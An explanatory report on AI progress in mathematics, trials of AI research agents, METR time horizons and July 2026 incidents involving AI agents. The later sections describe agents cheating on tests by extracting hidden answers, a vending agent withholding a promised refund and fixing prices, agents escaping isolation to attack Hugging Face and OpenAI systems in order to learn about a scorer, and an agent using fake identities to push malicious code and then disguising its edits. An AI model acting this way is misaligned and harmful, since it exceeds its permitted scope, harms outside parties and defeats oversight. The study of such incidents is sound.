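In October 2026, OpenAI announced far more results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. That is about 234 full solutions from the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed to the model, or 6 percent. The model's success rate may be higher, since OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By the end of October, 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had solutions, many of them from this release.

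Nearly all the details of how the model worked come from OpenAI. The company says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

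Mathematicians have checked only part of the work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after the release because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in those without a Lean version.

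About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version, according to OpenAI's repository. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count of 127 solved problems. A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which might differ subtly from the original. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched the original problems.

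A related mismatch had turned up in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast certain algorithms can be. It released two of the proofs. Outsiders cannot yet assess the third, which is 1,147 pages long, because OpenAI withheld it while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it.

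Even if many of the unchecked proofs turn out to be wrong, AI systems can now solve some problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. To do so, they must make many evaluative judgments, such as which approach looks promising and when to give up on it. But a proof provides a fixed standard for all of these judgments. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post, quotes a line from the prompt that told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The model therefore did not have to decide whether the problem was worth solving or whether to try.

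This counts somewhat against Deutsch's claim that a thinker who cannot question its goals will eventually stop creating knowledge. He could reply that proving someone else's conjecture is not the same as inventing a new explanation. Also, no one has shown that OpenAI's model cannot question its goals, so its success does not show what a purely instrumental system could do.

### Judging the result

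Few fields have anything like Lean. Biologists and computer scientists have to judge whether their experiments answer the question and whether the answer is interesting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this by giving them the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data reaching a certain type of model.

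The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. Each agent had to write a paper worthy of a top conference. Researchers who had worked on the original paper graded each result. They rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on detecting changes 1 out of 6.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. The agents also started with sensible ideas, which both graders said resembled their own early approaches.

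Both agents then showed poor judgment. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

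Both agents could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and over about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found. It also raised essentially Nguyen's objection, that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that nothing would work. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but never started over. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool available to them.

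Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. They also note that this evidence is limited because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected 95 percent of papers at random would have about a 90 percent chance of rejecting both. The AI reviewer would also have to be tested on good papers to show that it can recognise good research.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have favoured their own methods. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The agents could not decline to submit a paper, which may have encouraged one of them to write up a negative result.

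But the researchers repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and the new agent failed in much the same way. It managed its budget even worse, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a real dataset to work with, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

Agents do much better when success is measured by a number. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which agents searched for better ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters for AI alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents were scored on the trained model's performance, and Wen and colleagues reported an improvement over a limited human comparison. The company Prime Intellect reported another project in which agents beat a human baseline at training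 a small language model quickly.

An agent that is given a score doesn't have to work out for itself which of two attempts was better, because the people who chose the score have already decided what counts as progress. This also holds for mathematics, where Lean can check a proof but not whether anybody will learn from it. In OpenAI's release, the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten was more favourable, finding that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

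### Choosing what to work on

People chose most of the problems in these trials. Bloom selected the Erdős conjectures, and the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers also wrote the questions for the agents. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the organization relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank another collection of open mathematical problems by significance. Rivalry influenced OpenAI's choice. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the company says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems that includes Navier-Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

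Some questions in the October release may be exceptions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Some were very specific, and others went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.

If they are right, the model can at least come up with questions that specialists take seriously. That would be weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because a model that generated thousands of questions at random would produce some good ones, and OpenAI decided which results to publish. Assessing the model's choices would require seeing everything it proposed, including the questions that led nowhere.

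The companies' own statements about their research also suggest a division of labour. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern, but that "people still set our research priorities". The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. A model could also lead a supervised project without having decided that the project was worth doing.

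It can be hard to tell who noticed that a problem was promising. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group had already recognised that the system was worth studying, whatever Claude added.

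A similar dispute followed a set of mathematical results that OpenAI published in August. One of them concerned soficity, a property of the algebraic structures called groups. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two earlier papers showed that human researchers had not been stuck on the problem. Readers who saw only OpenAI's publicity might have thought that the model had restarted research that had stalled.

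### Research taste

Scientists often call the ability to recognise fruitful questions and convincing results "research taste". The trials suggest that AI agents have less of it than one would expect from their technical skill. The agents might lack a general capacity to evaluate what they are doing. Or taste might be skill at predicting which work will turn out well, in which case they could learn it with enough training.

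Several of the failures are consistent with a missing capacity. The agents stopped exploring too early even though Kirgis and colleagues had told them to explore for longer. Two different models had the same problems. When the researchers asked a third model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' instructions in light of earlier failures, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, the sort of mistake it was supposed to prevent.

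Kirgis and colleagues link the agents' lack of creativity to a known weakness of language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. This weakness resembles the narrow intelligence that Müller and Cannon describe. It gives Müller and Cannon's view some support, because the agents were ineffective at their task as well as unimaginative.

Other details better fit the idea of an untrained skill. The agents had good initial ideas, and the AI reviewer noticed serious faults. In trial runs without extended reasoning, the agents wrote worse papers and hardly engaged with the literature, so more reasoning reduces at least some of the weakness. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their early beliefs.

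Giving up on a failing project may require only a comparison of probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks its present draft has a 2 percent chance of acceptance and a new approach would have a 10 percent chance. If it has four days left and nothing else to do, it should start again. The AI reviews gave the agents good reason to think their drafts had a low chance of acceptance. They might have carried on because they couldn't reliably estimate the chances of a new approach, or because they had not learned to act on such estimates. The factory program made the same kind of comparison when it abandoned its new plant.

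Training a model to make such estimates would be difficult. Lean can check most proofs soon after a model writes them, so a model can learn from a vast number of attempts, but a new line of research may take years to show its worth. Developers could instead train models on the verdicts of human reviewers, but those are unreliable, so the models would learn partly from noise. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

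Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Epoch AI tested taste separately from the rest of research. Researchers could do so by giving a model pairs of research proposals written after its training ended and asking which in each pair would prove more fruitful. They could then train it on the outcomes of other proposals and see whether it improved, both at these predictions and at running its own projects. If it became excellent at predicting but still continued its own failing projects, a lack of predictive skill could not fully explain why it continued them.

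For now the skill explanation fits the trials somewhat better, but two papers are too few to show which explanation is right. On either explanation, the agents lacked judgment about how to produce a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues did not ask them whether the paper was worth writing, or let them drop the task if they decided it was not.

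## AI agents observed on long tasks and in real networks

The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trials worked for up to six days, and nobody tried to stop them. An AI trying to overpower humanity would have to pursue its aim for much longer while people worked against it. Testing organisations have measured how well agents handle long tasks. In two incidents in July 2026, agents under test went beyond their tasks and acted against real companies and people.

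### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sums up an agent's ability to do long tasks in a number called the time horizon. It times skilled people on each task, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. If β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the agent should succeed at 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

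METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The people METR times start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers.

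Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR (2026) had already noted in January that the suite contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do.

Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. METR (2026) found in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight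 hours or more involved cheating. An agent that looks for the hidden answer has considered something outside the task its designers set, in order to score better on that task.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 16-hour limit may no longer apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

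Agents' success rates inside one company are also much lower than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update of its September post, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. From March to October, the estimate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's measure greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can do. The comparison with METR's results is loose, because OpenAI's tasks often depend on knowledge of its systems and the estimates are its own. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and taking control from people who resist would be messier than anything in either set of tasks.

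### Simulated attacks and businesses

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first foothold to full control, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each step is a subgoal, so a model that completes the attack has achieved a long sequence of subgoals in pursuit of one goal. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms.

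Vending-Bench, a long-running business simulation that Andon Labs introduced in 2025, gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the same task, but every model failed badly in some runs. In one, the agent wrongly concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

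Later models ran the vending machine business much better, but some behaved worse. In February 2026, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a simulated year. It finished with about $8,000 on average. It also promised a customer a refund that it never paid, and coordinated prices with competitors. Earlier models had failed because they lost track of facts, such as when a delivery would arrive. Opus 4.6 could avoid those failures without considering whether vending machine profits were worth having.

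Agents still fail at most long, realistic office tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced on 2 November 2026. GDPx covers 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, and allows eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, and every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the filters cannot explain the results in law.

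### Keeping to an assigned goal

An agent can also fail by gradually drifting from its goal. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues measured this in agents that traded simulated stocks, giving each an explicit goal and then exposing it to competing objectives. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text.

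Researchers ran newer models through the same simulation in 2026 and found that most resisted the pressure. But many adopted a weaker agent's drifted goal when they had to continue from that agent's record.

The agents in both cases seem to have drifted from their goals by imitating earlier text. No agent examined its goal and rejected it. The newer models were more capable and drifted less, which mildly supports the view that competence can grow while a goal stays fixed. But these goals came from a prompt, and nobody knows whether a model ever adopts such a goal as its final goal or follows it only as a means to something its training rewarded.

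### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. On 11 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its private database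 records and code. Many of the agents stopped running early the next day, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The agents had already worked out what data would count as proof. But they believed an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for getting the data in a forbidden way, and they hoped to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. In the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

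To learn why agents joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol classified 97 of them as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. This was the main motive for about 60 percent, while about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. About 5 percent of the attackers were copies of Sol, and Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drives its choices.

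Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others. One noted that its utility might already be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Karnofsky assumed in his argument from numbers that copies would coordinate, and here hundreds did so without instructions from people. They also hindered each other, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and took their silence as consent. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so their cooperation may not have been spontaneous.

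None of this came close to overpowering humanity. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and had none of their own. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the agents still running decided to wait for it to be restored. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning by the agents about evading human detection, though they could not rule out having missed some. Containment was not immediate, however. OpenAI has reported that agents compromised parts of its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

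### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

A few days later, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests began acting against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent, as some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left for them.

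In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, but the maintainer refused to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

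Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, the maintainer had a project to protect. The refusal is encouraging, but it is a single case. AISI acknowledges that several of the attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, but in others an agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed. AISI also cannot tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the test, the maintainer was no safer, but the incident is weaker evidence of what the agent would knowingly do to a real person.

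### Leaving the frame

These incidents are strong evidence that an agent can look far beyond a narrow task for the sake of that task. The ExploitGym agents had to attack programs, but they also thought about how someone would grade their work, which other agents were running, and what a distant company might have stored. AISI's agent had to solve a puzzle in a simulated network and ended up studying the people who maintained a real project. Omohundro's imaginary chess computer similarly turns from the board to its opponents' psychology.

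Müller and Cannon suspect that whatever lets an AI look beyond its task would also let it question the task. The agents' reasoning gives this some support. Many of them recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete the company's machines, but continued using stolen credentials. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. One of them observed that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but went ahead after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

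The agents' doubts were about which means to use. An agent that declines to break into a company limits what it will do for a passing score without questioning whether the score is worth having.

Like the models in the persuasion experiments, these agents had learned from human writing and may have had evaluative capacities they did not use, including the ability to question their goals. The incidents therefore do not show that a system without such capacities could have done the same. They do fit a possibility that Müller and Cannon rejected, that an AI might be able to reflect on its goals but never do so. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had this ability, it did not protect the company, because they did not use it.

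The agents' goals are also unclear. The instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, so an agent devoted to the assigned task might have reported that it was impossible. Most seem to have cared about passing instead, perhaps because training had rewarded it, while those that sacrificed their own runs were serving the group. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI withheld some details of its training, so outsiders cannot identify the model's final goal independently of what it did. The incident is therefore better evidence about the range of means an agent will consider than about whether its final goal stays fixed.

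### Plausible steps and human norms

AI agents have violated ordinary norms by breaking into a company and by inventing people to wear down a maintainer. This refutes Heylighen's expectation that language models will propose only steps that ordinary human norms make plausible, if "plausible" means that people would approve of the steps. Tamindir reports that models in the GDPx tests broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts.

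If "plausible" only means familiar from human writing, his claim is consistent with these cases, because novels and news reports often describe burglary, cheating in exams and false identities. But on that reading the claim offers little reassurance, as with his own example of blackmail. Reinforcement learning can also make a model depart from what people would write, because an unusual step can become likely if it has often led to success.

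Human norms did influence the agents, but selectively. The agents thanked each other, apologised for false alarms, and often respected requests to hold off. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found email credentials on a computer the group had broken into and asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first one obeyed. The agent that objected went by the same name as the one that found the first way into Hugging Face's systems.
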